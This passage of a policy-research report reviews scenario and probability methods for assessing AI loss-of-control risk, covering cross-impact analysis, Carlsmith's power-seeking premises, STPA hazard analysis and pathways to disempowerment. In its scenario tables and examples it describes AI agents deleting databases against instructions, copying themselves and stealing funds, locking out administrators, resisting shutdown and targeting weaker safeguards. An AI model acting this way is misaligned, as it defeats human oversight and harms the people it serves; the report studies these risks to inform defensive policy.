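Experts can give approximate answers, and analysts can calculate the range of probabilities those answers allow instead of filling the gaps with assumptions. In the three-event case, the initial probabilities alone put the chance that monitoring fails between 0 and 50 per cent. The answers about pairs of events narrow the range to between 32 and 37 per cent. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) suggested that limits of this kind could replace simulation.

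Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, developed the idea for safety decisions. They keep every scenario, because they argue that judging a system's safety from a selected few underestimates the total risk, and they calculate the highest and lowest risk that the experts' answers allow. They also check each answer as the expert gives it. In the three-event case, the program would show the unit's experts after the first five answers that the sixth has to be at least 53 per cent, so nobody would need to search for the mistake afterwards.

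Salo and colleagues define a cross-impact as P(A given B)/P(A), the factor by which event B changes the probability of event A. In the illustrative case, automated research doubles the probability of high autonomy, from 30 to 60 per cent, and high autonomy doubles the probability of automated research, from 40 to 80 per cent. The factor is always the same in both directions, so experts need to answer only half as many questions.

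One test of the method used a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine factors that form 1,152 scenarios. With only the initial probabilities, the upper limit on the risk that radiation would exceed a safety threshold was 57.6 per cent. Adding the links between factors lowered it to 57.1 per cent, and also assuming that six of the factors were almost independent of each other lowered it to 42.7 per cent. The figures are illustrative and do not measure the safety of the site, but they show how much the result can depend on assuming that factors are unrelated.

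A factor that is the same in both directions cannot show which event causes the other, or whether either does. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) gives the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. When one is ringing, the other is more likely to be ringing too, but neither sets the other off.

This matters when the unit uses the results to test a policy. Gordon tests a policy by changing the probabilities it would affect and running the matrix again. In the table, the chance of inadequate alignment falls from 80 to 30 per cent if AI research stays in human hands. But this may be because reckless developers both automate early and neglect alignment. If so, a treaty against automation would leave the recklessness in place, and the chance of inadequate alignment would fall by much less. Before it credits binding limits with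 the full benefit, the unit has to ask its experts how likely inadequate alignment would be if a treaty prevented automation.

### The number of questions

Katzke objects to clusters of forecasts because 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and the same objection applies here. Gordon's method requires 182 conditional probabilities for 14 events, because he asks about each pair in both directions. Forty events require 1,560, and he warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He adds that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

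Fourteen yes-or-no events form 16,384 scenarios, so even 182 answers are far too few to determine the probability of each one. Many different sets of probabilities would fit the answers equally well, and Roponen and Salo's program chooses one close to an even spread. This default is reasonable, but it can understate the chance that several things go wrong together.

Their main remedy is to leave out pairs with no direct link. If the autonomy of critical systems tells us nothing more about alignment once we know who does the research, the experts can skip that question. If each of the 14 events depended directly on at most two earlier ones, they would have at most 25 pairs to judge. However, leaving out a pair assumes that the two events have no direct link, and assumptions of this kind made most of the difference at Dessel. The unit should publish a list of the pairs it left out and explain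 why.

Roponen and Salo used the method to study how 3D printing could affect the Finnish Defence Forces. The experts rated 11 factors with three outcomes each, which form 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop calculated all the probabilities in under four seconds. Some of the experts' answers were incoherent. One set implied that steady growth in the industry would make some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely. Like SMIC, the method finds probabilities that fit such answers as closely as possible. It can also list the answers that fit worst so experts can reconsider them. The study estimated a 41 per cent chance that 3D printing would play no major role in the supply of spare parts, in peace or in a crisis.

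The deeper objection is that scenarios shouldn't have probabilities at all. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first planners at Shell and SRI were adamant about this, although very few analysts were using probabilities in the first place. Derbyshire made the objection more carefully, listing seven concerns. Roponen and Salo think their method partly answers three of them. One is that adding a scenario normally means taking probability away from the others. With their method, if the unit adds a fourth event, each of the eight scenarios above splits in two, and the 19.2 per cent in the top row becomes two smaller figures with the same total. They concede that no calculation can remove other concerns, such as the subjectivity of the experts' judgements, but they hope that careful ways of questioning experts will help.

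### Panels simulated by a language model

A language model can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, debated every link between states of different factors, and had to agree on one score for each link. This produced 1,890 scores, each with a confidence level from 1 to 5. The program varies the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence is low, to test which pathways persist.

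The transcript of the discussions has more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the argument behind any score. Few human panels leave such a record, though reading it would take about 17 hours. The confidence levels are harder to trust, because the model that gives the scores also rates its own certainty, and nobody has compared those ratings with how often it is right. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would somewhat reduce shared blind spots.

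Their panel produces scores for the consistency method (cross-impact balances) but no conditional probabilities. In the follow-up study, Ross warns that the share of simulated runs ending in a particular state is not the probability of that state. The unit could instead ask a model for conditional probabilities and check them for coherence, for example by asking about each pair of events in both directions on separate occasions. Contradictions would be a reason to reject the answers, but coherent answers could still be wrong.

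Nobody appears to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that estimates the risk of loss of control from a full set of conditional probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) encourages AI companies to use cross-impact analysis, but "encourage" is the weakest of its three levels of endorsement. The only application to AI it cites is the study by Kilian and colleagues, who did not ask for conditional probabilities.

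### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known probability estimate for loss of control uses a single chain of events instead of a full matrix. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the argument that AI could seize power into six premises and estimated the chance of each, given that all the earlier ones are true. These are the figures he first published in 2021, for the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance of all premises so far |
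|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
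| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By 2022 Carlsmith had doubled his overall estimate to above 10 per cent (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2022). Small changes can have this effect. Raising only the two 40 per cent probabilities to 57 per cent would double the result.

A chain like this is automatically coherent and requires only six judgements, although six yes-or-no premises could combine in 64 ways. But Carlsmith himself lists several ways it can mislead. One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give later ones too low a probability. In the three-event case, an expert who ignored the earlier events entirely when judging the later ones would multiply 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 and get 6 per cent instead of 19.2.

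Splitting an argument into more premises also tends to lower its total probability, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 80 per cent each give a total of 26 per cent, while twelve give 7 per cent. There is no single correct way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes nearly the same argument with a different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

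The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound on its probability if the individual estimates are right. In the illustrative case, a chain that runs from automated research through inadequate alignment to high autonomy has a probability of 19.2 per cent, but monitoring fails in 33.8 per cent of futures. An analyst who followed only the chain would miss more than two-fifths of the failures.

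He still uses numbers because he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Critics can dispute a specific premise. For example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of this idea, and that neither the leading arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that version. A reader who agrees might lower the probability of the third premise from 40 to 10 per cent, though not to zero, because an unproven premise can still be true. This would cut the original total from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent.

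### From a chain to a network

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to represent several routes at once. Its 2022 report maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI as a network, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The parts on how AI might reach human level and how fast it would improve afterwards feed into later questions, such as whether people would notice and correct a misaligned system in time. The team built the network in software that can accept probabilities, but the report mainly describes the network's structure and gives no overall estimate comparable to Carlsmith's. The network makes it harder to overlook a route, but it requires many more judgements about how several causes combine.

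The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional probabilities to decide which questions are worth asking. For a 2024 report, it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about developments that would change their minds about AI risk. It arranged the resulting 75 questions in "conditional trees", whose branches show how each answer would change the forecast. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

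The unit could use the same idea to decide what to monitor. From the table, it would estimate a 34 per cent chance that monitoring fails. That estimate would rise to 80 per cent if the unit learned that AI had taken over most AI research, and fall to 3 per cent if it learned that this would not happen. Learning about the autonomy of critical systems would change the estimate less, to 70 or 18 per cent. The pace of automated research is therefore better to monitor, provided the experts' conditional probabilities are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's result has the same limitation, because it measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may expect to learn the most from a development that turns out to have little to do with the risk.

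## Writing loss-of-control scenarios

All three events in the cross-impact example could happen without a loss of control. AI could do most AI research, run the power grid and have aims its developers never intended, and people might still shut it down in time. Before the government unit can write a loss-of-control scenario, it has to decide what counts as loss of control, and published definitions disagree.

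### What counts as losing control

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. It defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not say for how long. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, defines it more strictly. Its 2025 edition required AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

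The table applies the three wordings to four events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, discuss the first and third events. The second is the Nova incident from the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, and the fourth is illustrative.

| Event | EU Code, read literally | "No clear path" | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
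| An AI coding agent deletes a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing | yes | no | no |
| An AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals $140,000 before people shut it down | yes | no | no |
| AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people disconnect it only after a long struggle | yes | yes | yes |
| People can stop an AI system, but only by switching off the national power grid | yes | no | yes |

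Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include the deleted database, because the Code uses "systemic risk" only for dangers with a significant impact on the EU market.

The definition of loss of control can bias the unit's decision before anyone writes a scenario. If a loss of control must be permanent to count, an emergency team can prevent one but never end one, which makes emergency capacity look weak. If every coding agent that disobeys an instruction counts, most losses of control are small and brief, and monitoring looks better than it should.

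Whether people can regain control also depends partly on what the unit does. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates losses that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, and argues that preparation can move a scenario from the second group to the first. For example, a switch that physically shuts down a power station gives its operators a way to regain control. The unit should therefore use a broad definition like the Code's and record separately how long recovery would take in each scenario and what it would cost.

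Definitions also differ on whether the AI has to resist human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its loss-of-control chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. The chapter leaves out passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they exercise little meaningful oversight. The Singapore Consensus includes both.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues go further and define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A town that can switch off all its AI systems, but cannot then keep its water running, has lost some control over its water supply. The definition is useful for slow scenarios, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control of this kind have long been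 possible, so a unit that adopted the definition would have to explain why its scenarios were about AI in particular.

### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues tried to settle what researchers mean by loss of control by reviewing the scenarios in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 that explained in detail how events led to an outcome, either as a story or as an argument, and that fit at least one of four definitions, including those of the Code and the 2025 Safety Report. Only 12 of the 40 had an outcome concrete enough for an estimate of its economic cost. The team matched half of the 12 to published cost estimates for similar disasters and made its own rough calculations for the rest.

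Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The share of extinctions partly reflects the last filter, since it is unusually easy to define extinction and estimate its cost, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't infer that a third of all 40 scenarios end in extinction.

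The scenarios are usually set in the United States. When a scenario did not specify a location, the team assumed the United States so that the costs would be comparable. A government elsewhere would need different scenarios, because it might have no legal power over the developer or the data centres involved.

Stix and colleagues then sorted the scenarios by cost. They called an event a "deviation" if it cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. "Strict" loss of control is an existential catastrophe such as extinction, and "bounded" loss of control covers everything in between. Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold.

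Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. But they had selected works on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such scenarios usually write about disasters. The gap among less severe events may therefore reflect only what writers consider worth a story. If the Nova incident cost only the stolen $140,000, the loss would be a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and the incident would count as a deviation even though an AI system had escaped its developer. Stix and colleagues do allow that some deviations may be early warnings.

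The team also uses the same dollar cost estimate to plot both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but short, or a change that does little visible damage but never ends.

A gradual loss of influence would be a change of the second kind. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises American GDP by almost a third. Even if people in that economy had lost any real say in how it was run, a measure of economic damage would show a large gain. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, and they call economic impact an imperfect proxy. Their review is a good guide to which sudden disasters researchers have described in detail, but its omission of gradual ones is not evidence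 that they matter less.

### What the academic literature takes for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found 233 articles in English. After removing duplicates, they read 188 abstracts, kept 110 articles for closer study and analysed 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

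Bareis and colleagues found that many articles define AI through competition with people and treat success at games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability. Many also invoke consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often as something AI will simply acquire. Estimates of dates and probabilities are common, and Bareis and colleagues think they make speculation look more precise than it is. Almost no article discusses the chips, electricity, investment, ownership and politics that AI development depends on. They conclude that the futures these articles describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policy makers should prioritise.

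The last finding applies to the unit's own scenarios. One of the five drivers, concentration of developers, partly covers ownership, but none concerns money, chips or electricity. Race assumes that investors keep paying for ever larger systems. The unit could write a version in which they stop and check whether emergency capacity is still the best option.

Bareis and colleagues' conclusion about plausibility is harder to accept. They report their findings as "many", "some" or "almost no" articles, without counts, so a reader cannot tell how common each assumption is. The 81 articles also include critics of these assumptions, such as Thorstad, who argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will slow AI progress. Bareis and colleagues concede that peer-reviewed databases miss some views, and suggest that critics publish elsewhere. Many people who write detailed AI scenarios also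 publish outside these databases. *AI 2027*, which appeared after the search, discusses computing power, spending and government policy at length.

A poor argument for a scenario also doesn't make the scenario impossible. For example, writers don't need to assume that AI is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception and similar capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

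Experiments offer a more direct test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control. It judges the overall evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws. This rating is not an estimate of probability. The paper finds some evidence that AI systems deceive strategically, conflicting evidence on whether they can replicate on their own, and slightly more evidence against situational awareness than for it. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

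Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but the team's verdict is not alarmist. It is also dated, because the evidence covers models only up to mid-2025. By November 2026, Wharton's scenarios could start from an incident outside the laboratory, in which AI agents breached Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues add that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The unit should therefore expect weak evidence whether the risk is large or small, so weak evidence is a poor reason to leave loss of control out of the scenario set.

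### Sudden and gradual pathways

A useful scenario shows where people could still have changed the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the sudden version, a superintelligent AI system (the hazard) attacks people (the event), causing extinction (the consequence). In the gradual version, AI with general abilities replaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy.

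Three steps are too few for planning. The unit could extend Race into a longer sequence and write down what might interrupt each step:

| Sudden pathway | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| 1. A developer lets AI do most of its AI research | Binding limits on automated research |
| 2. The next system has aims its developers neither intended nor detected | Independent testing before anyone uses it |
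| 3. The developer gives the system wide access to its own infrastructure | Rules on what AI may change without human approval |
| 4. Engineers see warning signs, but managers fear losing their lead | A named person with the power and duty to stop work |
| 5. The government orders a shutdown, and the system keeps running | The means to isolate data centres and networks |
| 6. Isolation cuts off essential services | Backup services that work without AI |

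Drift, where slow progress fails to solve alignment and AI runs critical systems anyway, leads to a different sequence:

| Gradual pathway | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| 1. Power companies hand decisions to AI to cut costs | Rules on which decisions need a person |
| 2. Human controllers retire and nobody replaces them | Regular drills without AI |
| 3. Small faults multiply, and companies buy more AI to deal with them | Shared reporting of faults |
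| 4. Too few people are left who can run the grid by hand | A paid reserve of trained controllers |
| 5. The government orders a shutdown, hospitals lose power, and it withdraws the order | Backup power and a shutdown in stages |

The gradual pathway doesn't require any AI system to resist being shut down. People could still turn the systems off, but the consequences would be too severe for anyone to do so. A writer who took the Code's definition literally might not count this as a loss of control, but Chin and colleagues would.

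Chin places most interventions early in the sudden pathway, before anyone builds a superintelligent system. He places them later in the gradual pathway, because people want generally capable AI and governments will find it hard to restrict. That would make binding limits more useful in sudden scenarios and emergency capacity more useful in gradual ones. But a late intervention can still need early preparation. For example, a reserve of grid controllers needed in 2034 would have to start training years earlier.

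The words "sudden" and "gradual" can also mislead, because a slow build-up may end abruptly. Chin compares the gradual pathway to the Flash Crash of May 2010. Financial firms had taken years to automate trading, but American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour.

For each intervention, the unit should write down who could act, what they would know at that point, and how much time they would have. The story needs dates so that readers can tell whether the intervention would come in time. Suppose engineers need 10 days to confirm a warning sign, ministers need 14 to decide, and the emergency team needs 3 to act. If people can no longer isolate the system after 20 days, the intervention would come a week too late. If ministers took only 5 days to decide, the whole process would take 18 days, which is just soon enough.

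The story should also continue after the shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes containment, which stops the incident, then removal of the threat, then recovery. If people restore services before removing the threat, the incident starts again. He recommends prepared steps of increasing severity against a hostile AI system, and automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, for accidents. However, he counts gradual disempowerment as an accident, and circuit breakers don't suit it because they are designed for a quick reset, which doesn't bring back skills that people have lost.

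### Scenarios from hazard analysis

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have a more systematic way to think of such failures, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI.

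STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure: who gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. Next they ask how each order could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen. An order can be unsafe in four ways, which the unit can apply to its shutdown order:

| How the order can be unsafe | Example |
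|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Ministers wait for proof that the system is dangerous |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | A false alarm cuts off a hospital's power |
| It comes at the wrong time | It arrives after the system has done the damage |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Ministers lift it before engineers find the cause |

The unit's scenarios so far have mostly covered orders that the AI or the power companies do not carry out. In the last three of these four cases, the system might obey perfectly.

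The number of scenarios grows quickly. Five kinds of order, each unsafe in four ways, with five possible causes for each unsafe order, give 100 scenarios. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by grouping causes into archetypes. They used documents published by real companies to model a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. A language model proposed causes for each unsafe order, and a second instance of a model grouped them. For example, a command to stop the AI is unsafe if it comes too late. In one archetype, the safety team knows what to do but the approval procedure is slow. In another, the warning reaches the team late.

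This grouping keeps more of the information a planner needs than Kilian and colleagues' clusters, which combine driver states because people rated them similarly. It separates a slow procedure from a late warning, which matters because the two have different remedies. But the unit would again be relying on AI to suggest how AI could go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe their results as candidates, not a complete list.

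They also found that the companies' published safety policies name someone who can expand the use of a new AI system before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. Scenario writers can still use this gap as a realistic basis for step 4 of the sudden pathway, in which engineers see the danger and nobody has clear authority to stop work.

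STPA is used to find unsafe orders, so Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how good controls become less effective through ordinary use. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more AI-written code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards weaken together.

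An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has five safeguards and each fails 30 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together in 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent of cases. Now suppose commercial pressure is intense in a fifth of cases, where each safeguard fails 80 per cent of the time, and each fails only 17.5 per cent of the time in the rest. The average failure rate is still 30 per cent, but all five now fail together in

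0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.175⁵ ≈ 6.6 per cent

of cases, which is 27 times as often. A scenario in which every safeguard fails may look far-fetched to someone who imagines five separate pieces of bad luck, but it needs only one common cause.

FRAM assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it does not cover an AI system that adapts its behaviour to get around them. STPA can include a system with its own goals, but Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control loop with human controllers. They left out interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves and situations with no single controller. STPA therefore suits the middle of the sudden pathway, which happens inside one company, better than the gradual pathway, in which hundreds of companies each make a sensible decision. STPA also doesn't rank its scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank them because no public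 data show how often such failures occur. The unit could start with the scenarios that would change which option is best.

### Erosion, strategy, recovery and irreversibility

Each of the three schools represents some parts of these pathways better than others. Trend-impact analysis handles gradual erosion well, as long as the unit projects people's ability to take over as well as AI's capability. Suppose 1,000 controllers can run the grid by hand at the start of 2027, their number falls by 15 per cent a year, and a shutdown is safe only with at least 300. The number drops below 300 in mid-2034. If companies respond to a blackout at the start of 2031 by training 200 more, that date moves to mid-2036, just beyond the unit's horizon of 2035.

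A storyline in intuitive logics can describe the same decline year by year. But the method gives each driver two extreme outcomes, which encourages writers to treat control as either intact or gone. La Prospective's MICMAC matrix can reveal a loop in which automation erodes skills and lost skills lead to more automation, though its scores don't show when this happens. Morphological analysis can include slow progress with inadequate alignment, unless its users exclude that combination by rule, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

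When AI systems act strategically, the advantage shifts to methods that represent them as actors. La Prospective can give an AI system its own row in a table of actors, and a workshop can have a participant play it, although users of either method have to guess its aims. Probabilities are more likely to mislead. Suppose two routes lead to a loss of control, and safeguards block 90 per cent of attempts on the first and 50 per cent on the second. If accidents take each route equally often, the safeguards stop 70 per cent of them. A system that knows where the safeguards are weaker will choose the second route, where they stop only 50 per cent of attempts. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent improves protection against accidents but not against this system. Experts who estimate probabilities for the unit therefore have to say whether they are thinking of an accident or an opponent.

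Recovery gets little attention in published scenarios. In *AI 2027*, people either lose control permanently or stop the dangerous system in time, so neither ending shows them regaining control. La Prospective is well suited to recovery scenarios because it can start from a desired future. The unit could assume that people have regained control by 2035 and reason back to what they must have kept: trained staff, spare equipment, and a government whose orders people still follow. The backwards logic method, used in intuitive logics, would start from a failed recovery instead.

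Scenario writers can then use cross-impact analysis to compare the options. Suppose experts put the chance of a loss of control by 2035 at 10 per cent, and the chance that people recover from it at 60 per cent with emergency capacity and 20 per cent without. The chance of a permanent loss is then 4 per cent with emergency capacity and 8 per cent without. The recovery figures would be little more than guesses, because there is no record of similar recoveries, but asking for them stops the experts from treating every loss of control as final.

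If a loss of control is permanent, the chance that it has already happened also rises every year. Suppose an event that causes such a loss has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. If people always recover within a year, they are without control about 2 per cent of the time. If they never recover, the chance that they have lost control reaches 15 per cent after eight years and keeps rising. Trend-impact analysis can include a permanent loss because its experts estimate how much of an event's effect lasts. Cross-impact balances need a special rule to do so, since they allow any driver to change back. A story in intuitive logics can end with the loss, but only if the group found that ending plausible enough to write.

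The unit's 0-to-10 payoff scale is a problem in all three schools because a permanent loss of control can score at most a few points worse than an expensive but temporary failure. The unit could instead set a limit on the chance of permanent loss, then compare payoffs only among the options that meet the limit. If the limit were 5 per cent, emergency capacity would pass, with a 4 per cent chance of permanent loss. But if developers took more risks because they expected the emergency team to rescue them, and the chance of losing control rose from 10 to 13 per cent, the chance of permanent loss would rise to 5.2 per cent and emergency capacity would fail.

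## Presenting scenarios to the people who decide

A minister will probably make the final choice between the unit's three options, and may have half an hour for the scenarios. The unit has to decide how many scenarios to show, how detailed to make them, whether to attach probabilities, and which warning signs to include.

Even carefully built scenarios can fail to influence the people who decide. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, attributes this to irrelevant information, a lack of support from the people concerned, and a weak connection to the organisation that should use the scenarios. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they had built their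 scenarios or used them in strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

### How many scenarios, and which

Planners usually develop a small set of contrasting scenarios, and the number is largely a matter of custom. Three is risky because readers may treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal left a middle scenario out of their experiment so that participants would think about the extremes (*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, 2019).

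The unit now has five scenarios, and it could show the minister four of them in two pairs. AI research is automated in Race and Thaw, and led by humans in Calm and Drift. The best option differs between the two scenarios in each pair. Tangle can go in an annex because its best option, emergency capacity, is also the best option in Race. The people who design that capacity will still need Tangle, because backup services matter more in that scenario than powers to shut AI down.

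The other scenarios readers see also affect how they judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts. Race may therefore look worse beside Calm than it would alone. The unit could have each official score the options in one scenario before seeing the others, with different officials starting from different scenarios.

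### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. Their paper *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983) reports estimates from 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the less likely story easier to believe.

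Scenarios contain many details that can make them seem more likely than they are. Suppose slow research with inadequate alignment has an 18 per cent chance, as in the cross-impact example. If the storyline for Drift adds a regional blackout that has a 30 per cent chance in such a future, the whole story has only a 5.4 per cent chance. A reader who can picture the blackout may still think the story has become more likely.

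Detail also changes minds, so removing it is not a complete solution. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that scenarios may need elaborate arguments to influence experienced executives. Paul Schoemaker, who studied scenario planning as both participant and observer, argued in 1993 that its psychological benefit seems to come from using one bias against another. A vivid story makes a neglected future feel likely, which counteracts people's excessive confidence in the future they expect. This may get a minister to consider Drift, but it leaves them with a poor estimate of its probability. The unit can keep the blackout in the story, label it as an illustration, and attach any probabilities only to the driver states listed at the top.

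Adding more scenarios can distort estimates too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that when experts on Canada and Japan worked through several detailed scenarios for each country, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The effect was stronger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, although the foxes were generally the better forecasters. Readers who are open to every scenario may therefore be the most likely to overestimate the probability of each one.

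Suppose the unit's experts put the chance of a loss of control by 2035 at 10 per cent. Asked separately about three mutually exclusive routes to it, they answer 8, 7 and 5 per cent, which add up to 20. Either total could be more accurate, and the experts may have overlooked a route when they gave the first answer. The unit should show them both totals and ask them to resolve the difference. Splitting an argument into a chain of premises, as Carlsmith does, tends to lower the estimate instead.

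### How scenarios change readers' judgement

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margin and market share after using scenarios, but he had no control group. In a controlled experiment in 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not.

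Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops with experts whose advice American transport agencies wanted. Before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each of several investments over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to a group, which discussed one scenario in the morning and saw the others in the afternoon. At an ocean port, nearly 70 per cent of 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed, again with no significant overall shift in confidence.

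Judgements tended to move in the direction of the scenario. After the morning session at the port, 288 of 404 judgements had changed, and 47 per cent of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, the figure was 63 per cent. When it had found the investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers measured the judgements of the same experts whose votes defined "useful". There was also no control group, so some answers might have changed without any scenario. Still, a minister who reads only Race will probably come away keener on emergency capacity, and one who reads only Thaw keener on binding limits. The unit may therefore in effect be making the recommendation when it chooses which scenario goes on top.

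In a third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible way fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the experts saw several scenarios. The statistical test treated all 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13, so the result is less certain than it looks. Flexibility is not always an advantage. For example, monitoring lets the unit change its decision later, but it has the lowest payoff in Race.

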